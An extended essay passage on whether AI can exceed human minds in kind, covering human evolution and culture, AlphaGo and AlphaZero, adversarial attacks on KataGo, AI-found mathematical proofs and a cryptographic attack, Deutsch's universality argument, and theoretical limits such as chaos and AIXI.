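Yudkowsky thinks humans got ahead of other animals mainly because their individual brains were better. Evolution shaped those brains for tasks such as chipping stone tools, carrying water and outwitting rivals, but they can also design a nuclear power station, even though no ancestor had practised metallurgy or reactor physics. He infers that a modest change in a brain's design can bring ability in many fields at once, because evolution could have made only a limited number of changes since humans split from chimpanzees.

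The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of our success as a species to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who starved in places where the local people lived well. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha people used as food. They did not prepare it the Yandruwandha way, which removes a toxin, and they grew weaker the more they ate. The explorers had human brains and a strong incentive to think, but they lacked what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations of trial and error. The economist Robin Hanson likewise argues that the decisive human advantage was the ability to copy and share useful practices, which let innovations accumulate across a whole population.

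Culture cannot be the entire explanation, because chimpanzees do not acquire human culture even when people raise them. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. Gua was ahead of him in many ways but never learned to speak, while Donald began to imitate her food calls. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months. Something in the human brain must make culture possible, even if culture then explains most of the difference in capability.

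A small improvement in that ability could have made a group far more capable. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post on what human evolution implies for AI, cites a model of how skills pass from one individual to the next. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it passes through about twenty, and at 99 percent about a hundred. Halving the error rate doubles the time in which someone might improve the skill.

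Better social learning and better individual thinking may also have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with their more solitary Bornean relatives. Both groups lived in similar zoo conditions, but the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. More chances to learn from others may have favoured brains that were also better at learning alone. Whiten (2020) adds that research on the growth of human technology has neglected the role of non-social thinking. For example, someone has to understand a bow well enough to improve it before others can copy the improvement.

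### What each explanation implies for AI

If better brains account for most of the difference in ability between chimpanzees and people, the next large gain in AI could come from a design change that looks minor beforehand. The gain could appear in many fields at once, including some the system wasn't trained for. A further difference in kind above the human level would also be more plausible, but one large jump does not show that another is possible.

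If culture made most of the difference, making a single AI larger might not repeat the human leap. Pretraining has already given language models much of what human culture has written down, and that gain can't be repeated. Further progress would depend on finding new knowledge and passing it on, which requires time and contact with the world. Digital minds would be very good at passing knowledge on, because copying a file introduces almost no errors. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that cultural evolution among advanced AI systems would eventually be much faster than ours, since speech and writing limit how much people can pass on. The result would be closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to one brilliant machine.

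Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questions whether the human leap is a guide to AI progress. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. These abilities are very valuable to a large group over many generations, but an individual who passes on knowledge may gain almost nothing from it. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but there was little selection pressure for them. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness. They should adopt each simple improvement as soon as it becomes available, so useful ability should rise more steadily than it did in our ancestors.

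*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds this plausible but not fully convincing. It considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important. It gives 45 percent to Christiano's explanation, that evolution was not selecting for culture, 40 percent to the possibility that culture is of little use to animals whose other abilities are limited, and 15 percent to the possibility that culture is too complex for them. The post also argues that developers may overlook some simple improvements. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, set out the limits of simple ones. Developers now leave most of the detailed design to training, and they can reward only what they can measure, so they may miss valuable abilities for much the same reasons evolution did.

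Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison for a different reason. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture removed that obstacle, which Pope argues is why human abilities then grew so quickly. AI developers have never faced the same obstacle, because they can keep the weights, data and methods from one model to the next.

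Pope's argument is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the sudden human leap, but it does not rule out a difference in kind. Small steps could still produce a machine that people could not match however long they had. Today's models also retain less than his comparison suggests, since most of what an agent learns on the job disappears unless its software saves it. Solving that problem would remove a bottleneck much like the one culture removed for people.

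## What superhuman play and AI mathematics show

Programs beat the world champion at chess in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016, and in 2026 AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. People can study the winning moves and the proofs, and ask whether the machine's advantage came from knowledge, speed, the amount it searched or a difference in kind. The record is longest for board games, because players have had about ten years to learn from the programs that beat them.

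### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. To build its Go program AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves in about 160,000 games between strong human players, then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who was winning. During a game, the first network suggested moves, a search program followed the likely replies many moves ahead, and the second network helped judge the resulting positions.

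In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players traditionally avoided such a move early in the game because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the side. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, and Lee spent more than twelve minutes on his reply. AlphaGo's first network, trained on human games, gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there. The program chose the move because it looked better after searching ahead, not because it was copying those games.

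Professionals soon admired the move and could explain its purpose, which was to gain influence over the centre of the board. They knew enough to appreciate it but had stopped considering such moves. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely, and the program then blundered and lost. A surprising move is therefore weak evidence of a different kind of mind.

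### AlphaZero

AlphaGo started from human games, but its successor AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules. It played at random at first and learned from the results of games against itself, using the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about four hours of training. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

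AlphaZero needed only four hours mostly because thousands of specialised chips were playing at once. Its full chess training took about 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day 12,000 years. It learned far less from each game than a person does. But nobody had programmed that knowledge into it beforehand, so it is good evidence that a machine can pass the best humans without copying them, at least where the rules are exact and many games can be played quickly.

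AlphaZero also relied less on search than older programs. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. Search still mattered a great deal. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program for Go, had an Elo rating of about 5,185 when it looked ahead and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest. A player with a 400-point Elo lead is expected to score about ten points in eleven games. Without search, the program was roughly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Most of its lead over professionals came from looking ahead quickly and accurately, which is a difference of degree.

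### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether people could learn chess ideas that AlphaZero had discovered. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared positions from the line of play AlphaZero chose with positions from lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern in the numbers that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

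They then kept only the patterns that passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve after training on examples of the pattern, which showed that the pattern was teachable. Second, the pattern had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than games between strong humans, which suggested that it was new to people.

Four top grandmasters each attempted about a dozen puzzles built on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. The last gain amounts to one puzzle. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without the solutions, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from warming up.

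Still, these players were among the best in the world, and a short lesson seems to have taught them something they had not learned in a lifetime of chess. The concepts they learned were within human reach by the teaching test for a difference in kind. But the researchers kept only ideas that a weaker network could learn from examples, so AlphaZero may have others that no grandmaster could learn.

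### How professional Go changed

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) looked for the same kind of learning in a whole profession. They collected 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the program's choice. The quality of play changed little for 65 years, then improved markedly after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also departed from previously played sequences more often, and their new moves were better than new moves had been in the past.

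Some of this improvement is memorisation, since professionals can learn the openings that a program recommends. The program that graded the play was also similar to the ones players study, so players who had learned to favour the same moves would score higher. But every game eventually leaves the memorised sequences, and these programs are so much stronger than people that their evaluations are probably right in most cases. So the improvement probably includes some real understanding. Professionals are still weaker than the programs, and can adopt their opening ideas much more easily than their ability to read thousands of continuations without error.

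### Amateurs who beat Go programs

Even a program that beats every professional can have a weakness an amateur can exploit. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general. Its best method was to let KataGo form a ring around some of its stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it, though a good human player would have seen the danger in time.

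Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo-based player, without a computer's help during play. The attacking program won 72 percent of the time even when KataGo searched ten million continuations for every move.

In 2024 members of the same group tested three defences: adding ring positions to KataGo's training, which its developers had done; repeated rounds of attack and retraining; and a different type of neural network. These defences helped against known attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program won roughly 80 to 90 percent of their games, mostly with variations on the ring.

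The flaw lowers KataGo's capability, because an opponent can deliberately produce the situation in which it fails, but it does not make Pelrine the better Go player. People had been playing against such programs for years before a machine found the method by playing millions of games. A program can be superhuman in a field without having a human-like understanding of everything in it, and people may not discover what is missing until they train another program to search for it.

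### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder test than Go because there is no fixed list of legal moves and a proof may need objects that nobody has defined. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number x, about one whole number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is one million. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis.

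On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the model was an unreleased version and that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether its $1 million prize applies. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The proof is 17.4 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Several independent checking programs had accepted the proof by the next day.

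*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The hypothesis is usually stated in terms of the zeta function. It says that the function's zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) that control the error in counting primes all lie on one vertical line. The hard estimate limits how far certain sums over the primes can rise across very long ranges of numbers. The next step shows that a zero to the right of the line would push the sums past that limit. The last step uses the symmetry of these zeros about the line: if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

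The tools behind the hard estimate come from established branches of number theory. This fits Zador's view in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures among the five. The numbers are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and his method sorted steps largely by the names of the files they were in. Williams is more cautious, and writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas.

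In March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The second may have happened. In October he speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050.

Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through possible chess moves, but AlphaZero is probably the better comparison. A proof with only 1,000 steps and ten options at each would have 10^1000 possible paths. No computer could try a noticeable share of them, so Claude must have been good at picking promising ones. It also had human help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made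 a crucial suggestion near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have depended on its human guide's expertise.

An earlier result shows more clearly how much searching is involved. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had instead built on earlier human research to raise the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. All 650 ideas from its first session failed. In the second, it directed about 60 other agents and downloaded 54 papers. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, roughly 23 million words, and led to a paper of about 35 pages. A mathematician could come up with any one of those ideas, but would need many years to write out and reject so many.

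Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shown it to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. It may be the best evidence on whether people could have proved the hypothesis unaided. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, the hypothesis was within human reach. For now, Claude's use of known tools from many fields and the scale of its search suggest that its lead came from wide knowledge and a lot of fast, well-directed searching.

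### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture provides better evidence of new ideas. A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns and rules that link them in pairs, so that fixing one unknown in a pair leaves only one value for the other that satisfies the rule. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one value and following the consequences. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes intractable when the best solution breaks even a few rules. If each unknown has enough possible values, it should be NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which some solution satisfies 99 percent of the rules from one in which no solution satisfies more than 1 percent. Few experts think there is a fast general method for solving NP-hard problems.

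OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with hundreds of other manuscripts. In *The Mathocalypse*, published the next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Arguments of this type usually rely on a code that rewrites each possible value as a much longer, redundant string, so that reading a few symbols exposes most errors. Moshkovitz found that the proof uses a completely new code with a "crazy recursive construction", which she called "some alien craziness" and distinguished from the two standard codes. She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. When she asked GPT-6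 Astra what one central component achieved, the model had to combine claims from all over the paper.

A construction that looks strange may still be one that people could have found. Moshkovitz thinks there may still be a proof that uses a more natural code. People were also making progress on their own. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three researchers who rushed to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had proved a weaker related conjecture, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, and they too had constructed a new error-correcting code. Minzer had worked on related questions for seven years. AI reached the stronger result first, with what looks like a new concept, but people were already working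 in the same direction.

Another result may be harder to explain as a faster version of human work. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^3 steps by the method taught in school, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since the late 1960s. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October, and in November proved that no method can lower it further. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the second proof. He had thought that proving the exponent must be above 2 would not be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. If he was right that human methods were so far from such a result, the proof probably contains an idea that people did not have. The teaching test would still be needed to establish a difference in kind.

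### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

On the same day in November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The distance between two corners is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. For a cube, the greatest distance is 3, which equals its six sides minus its three dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the greatest distance is ever more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that exceeded this limit by about 5 percent. Researchers then asked whether the greatest distance always stays within some polynomial in the number of sides, such as its square or cube.

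The answer matters because the simplex method, a standard way to plan factory output or delivery routes, moves along the edges of such a shape towards the best corner. If even the shortest path can be longer than any polynomial allows, no choice of route can make the method fast in every case. Experts had disagreed about the answer, whereas almost all of them believed the Riemann hypothesis. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, counts the disproof among major AI-driven results "in all areas of mathematics". He had led an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010, so it had already received human attention.

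*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Lean checked the argument, but that OpenAI has not said how much computing time the work took or how much people steered it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the result came from a long search or a quick insight. The clearest advantage so far is in finding the answer, since the 57-page argument is no longer than many human papers and specialists should find it far easier to study than the Riemann proof.

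### How much people understand

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding, and that AI companies harm the field by treating the problems as a benchmark. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede went further and did not accept the AI results as proofs, because they define a proof as something people can share, follow and gain insight from.

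Their definition describes what mathematicians want from a proof, but measuring capability requires specifying the goal first. AI has found out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which people had not done, but it has not yet explained why. Alpöge's short note on the main ideas did not make the reason clearer. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

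The length of the proof is a poor guide to its depth. Alpöge first said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called the figure a joke, put the true length at 60,000 pages and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Even 60,000 pages would take one person about 24 years to read at ten pages every working day. But mathematicians have coped with proofs too long for one person before. About a hundred people worked for decades on the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up more than 10,000 pages.

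Human proofs also often start out unreadable. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that as a student he checked every step of an early handwritten proof but couldn't give his adviser any intuition for it. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. AI can also help make proofs readable. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch expects people to produce enlightening accounts of these results, but says it will take time.

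In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas in that proof for themselves. A few weeks of confusion are therefore not evidence that the proofs are beyond human understanding. If mathematicians still could not use the Unique Games code on a new problem after years of study and good teaching, that would be much stronger evidence of a difference in kind.

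Until then, computers do much of the checking that people used to do by understanding the proofs. The models still make mistakes that a careful student might catch. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and corrected fourteen more. According to Aaronson, several AI results without Lean proofs had needed retraction by 20 November, but none with Lean proofs had.

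### The attack on HAWK

In cryptography, a successful attack is often easier to understand than a long proof. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. HAWK hides a simple grid of points in many dimensions behind a scrambled description. The owner of the secret key knows how to unscramble the description, but an attacker has to work out how.

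*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 cuts that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Even then, an attack may need more computing than most attackers have. HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

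Comparing 60 hours with two years overstates the model's lead a little, since few reviewers work on one scheme full time. The lead in speed is still large, and $100,000 is less than a specialist's yearly salary in many countries. The designers' quick withdrawal suggests that they could follow the attack once they were shown it, so the model's advantage was in finding the weakness rather than in understanding something they couldn't.

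People have broken well-studied schemes in much the same way. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for a US standard, after about five years of public review. They used a theorem from 1997, and their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Experts had overlooked a connection between two areas for years. An AI that knows both areas and can test ideas day and night should find more such connections, and sooner. The HAWK attack is good evidence of wide knowledge and fast search, but little evidence that the AI's ability differs in kind from people's.

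## Whether there is room above the human mind

AI's advantages in board games, mathematics and cryptography have come mostly from wide knowledge and fast search. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, would expect only advantages of this kind. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) rejects the worry that AI could become so good at thinking that people would be like insects beside it. In his view, one thinking mind can surpass another only in speed and memory.

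### Deutsch's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. All thinking is computation, and the human brain is a universal computer.
2. People can create any explanation that any mind can create.
3. An AI can therefore differ from people only in speed and memory, and technology can make these equal.

A universal computer can run any program any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. A phone can do everything a supercomputer does, only more slowly, and so can a person following the instructions with pencil and paper. In an essay hosted by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch calls this universality a deep property of the laws of physics. It means that a computer could in principle emulate the behavior of any physical object, including a brain.

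In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch responds to the view that love or mathematical insight needs special brain tissue, which other minds might have and we might lack. He says that any piece of brain only passes electrical signals and changes the concentrations of chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job. A surgeon could in principle add the device to someone born without that tissue.

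Most scientists would accept that brains are universal computers, but one universal computer may still run a far better program than another. To sort a million names, a program that compares every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good program makes about 20 million. Deutsch himself guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If he is right, the difference between ape and human minds, which is the clearest difference in kind we know of, is almost entirely a difference in software. A machine could likewise have better software than ours. The claim that brains are universal computers therefore leaves plenty of room for minds more capable than ours, and Deutsch's conclusion depends on the claim about explanations.

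### Whether people can explain everything

Deutsch defends that claim in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suspects that parts of reality are beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch writes that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help us overcome it. If no amount of automation could help, he argues, Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

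That does not follow. Dogs can't learn chemistry, but that doesn't make it supernatural, and a theory that only a machine could understand would still be an explanation. Deutsch would say that dogs create no explanations at all, whereas people crossed a threshold beyond which there are no further levels. But he offers this as a guess. In the same book he writes that thinking, consciousness and related attributes seem to have arrived together in humans, that we have little explanation of any of them, and that he only tentatively assumes they can't exist separately.

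Patel asks Deutsch what could prove him wrong. Deutsch replies that no experiment could, because the theory is philosophical. But he says every claim of a limit so far has been a bad explanation. He wants an argument for why a particular thing is beyond us, like the ones mathematicians have for propositions that no method can decide. Even then, he thinks we could understand a great deal. If the laws of physics contained a function whose values nobody could compute, physicists could still name it and study its properties.

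Patel also points to differences between people. In one survey, more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch says that, brain damage aside, such people could learn quantum computing if their interests and circumstances led them to it. He gives the example of a colleague who is able to learn Mandarin and would like to speak it, but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel objects that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that heredity matters more than choice. Deutsch answers that the twins may share some unknown trait that affects how adults treat them. This reply is weak because he can't say what the trait is. But even if heredity makes people differ in speed and memory, they could all still reach the same explanations eventually.

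Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether a mind above some level of ability can go on improving itself without limit, and whether people have reached that level. Every other animal seems to have a limit on what it can learn, and any fast learner needs built-in assumptions that make some things easy to learn and others hard. But people can describe a four-dimensional object in symbols and predict its properties, even though they cannot picture it. Hall is most persuaded by science, which has repeatedly replaced its basic concepts and shows no sign of an upper bound.

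He concludes that the scientific community has reached the unlimited level but that the average individual may be just below it. His evidence about individuals is weak, since it rests largely on the IQ of research scientists and the reputations of people such as Newton. If he is right, though, a machine could exceed every individual in kind by doing alone what science does collectively.

### Truths that may be closed to us

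In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view. He called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn saw no reason to think that people can grasp everything.

McGinn's main example was how the brain produces consciousness. We can observe our experiences only through introspection, and our brains only through the senses, as objects in space. McGinn argued that neither introspection nor the senses could give us a concept of whatever connects experiences to the brain. He thought the connection was natural and that a different kind of mind might understand it, so Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism does not apply to him.

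McGinn's example is not conclusive, because scientists often form concepts that neither introspection nor the senses provide, such as that of a quantum field. Long failure to solve a problem is also weak evidence that the human mind cannot solve it. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

Neither side can settle the matter by listing ideas that people can't have. But if an AI produced a theory of consciousness that made correct new predictions, and good students could not learn it after years of teaching, McGinn's view would become much more likely. No AI has done anything like that.

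### In principle and in a lifetime

Even if people can understand anything in principle, they may not have time to. Suppose a proof has a billion steps. Someone who read one step a second for eight hours a day would need about 95 years to finish it, and by then would have forgotten most of it. Deutsch accepts such limits. He mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and says we could not solve many cases of it within the age of the universe.

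A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that the brain's limited memory is a limit in kind as well as quantity. A truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has, and a finite memory restricts which theories a mind can entertain. Another commenter replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it, as they did by inventing writing.

This is Deutsch's own answer too. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. But whether the person understands the result depends on how the person and the computer divide the work. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. A person who runs an AI's program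 by hand is in the same position. One commenter says he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of logic correctly, but the child would not have known why he was doing it or been able to work out the rules again if he forgot them.

Einstein's pencil is different because Einstein understood what he wrote. Deutsch's answer works only if the added hardware becomes part of the person's thinking, and Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain so easily. No implant yet speeds up human reasoning, whereas computers get faster every year.

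The ten-year claim compares AI with people as they are, not with people who have had such an upgrade, so it is compatible with Deutsch's argument. He and the companies that expect superhuman AI could agree that a machine will do a century of research in a year. They would disagree only about whether people could eventually understand everything it found.

### How much room single tasks leave

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that headroom can be small for two opposite reasons. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well, as with predicting the toss of a fair coin.

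Heninger and Johnson concentrate on tasks that nobody can do well, and their main example is chaos. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast is useful for roughly:

d × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

If the error in a forecast doubles daily and the forecast is useless once the error reaches a thousand times its original size, the forecast lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only ten more days, as would another thousandfold improvement. Using intelligence to produce better instruments or models has the same diminishing returns.

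Weather is the classic case of a limit on prediction. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere did worse after about ten days than the historical average for the place and time of year. AI still had room to improve on existing forecasts. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 percent of the measures its developers compared, at ranges of up to 15 days. These gains were useful, but nobody expects AI to forecast next year's storms.

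Chaos also does not rule out every kind of prediction. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next March may still know how many rainy days to expect. Heninger and Johnson add that even these statistics can be unpredictable when the overall pattern shifts chaotically. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a particular person. Winning over a crowd, however, requires predicting only how people behave on average.

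### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence, some of which come from physics. A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, so a mind spread over the planet could not think very fast as a single unit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature uses at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10^21 bits a second at that minimum. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, this limit would allow about 7,000 times Carlsmith's figure on the same power.

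Time is a tighter limit. A study of whether patients survive for five years takes five years, unless someone can simulate patients accurately enough, and building things also takes time. Thought can't always replace missing observations either. If a library burned down and no copies of its books survived, no amount of intelligence would recover their exact text.

Computational complexity limits what even a fast machine can calculate. A salesman visiting 60 cities has about 7 × 10^79 possible round trips, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet in 2006 a team used a clever program to find the provably shortest route through 85,900 points. The program didn't have to check every route, because it could rule out vast numbers of them at once. Genewein and colleagues warn that complexity limits often describe the worst case, and that good solutions may take far less work in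 practice. Many of these limits are also unproven. The researchers mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size.

Logic sets some limits that better hardware cannot remove. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it.

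All these limits apply to people too, so they show only that there is a ceiling somewhere. Sotala argues that although prediction has limits, people are not necessarily close to them. Genewein and colleagues add that the list does not settle practical questions, such as whether a superintelligence could stop people ageing.

### AIXI

Theorists have also worked out what the most capable possible learner would do. Hutter's AIXI, which gets the top score on the measure he developed with Legg, begins with no knowledge of its surroundings. It treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis, and gives simpler ones more weight. It then repeats the following steps:

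1. It compares each hypothesis with what it has observed, and reduces the weight of those that predicted badly.
2. It considers every course of action open to it, and averages the reward it can expect over all the hypotheses by weight.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and begins again.

Suppose AIXI watches a lamp from Monday to Friday and finds it on every day. "Always on" might take 10 bits to describe and "on except at weekends" 14 bits. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so AIXI initially gives the first 16 times the weight of the second. Both fit the five observations, so the ratio stays the same. If the lamp is off on Saturday, AIXI rules out the first hypothesis. AIXI would give up some reward to check the lamp on Saturday if it expected the information to bring it more reward than it gave up, so it needs no separate rule about when to explore.

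No other agent can expect more reward than AIXI on a weighted average over all these environments, although a specialist may beat it in one of them. AIXI's method of prediction also makes the fewest errors on average, which sets a limit on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of data.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to weigh every possible program, including those that run forever without making a prediction. Identifying them all would mean solving the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. An approximation could try every program up to a certain length and stop each one after a fixed time. But there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, or only about a dozen typed characters. A machine that tested a billion billion of them a second would take 40,000 years, and ten more bits would multiply that by about a thousand.

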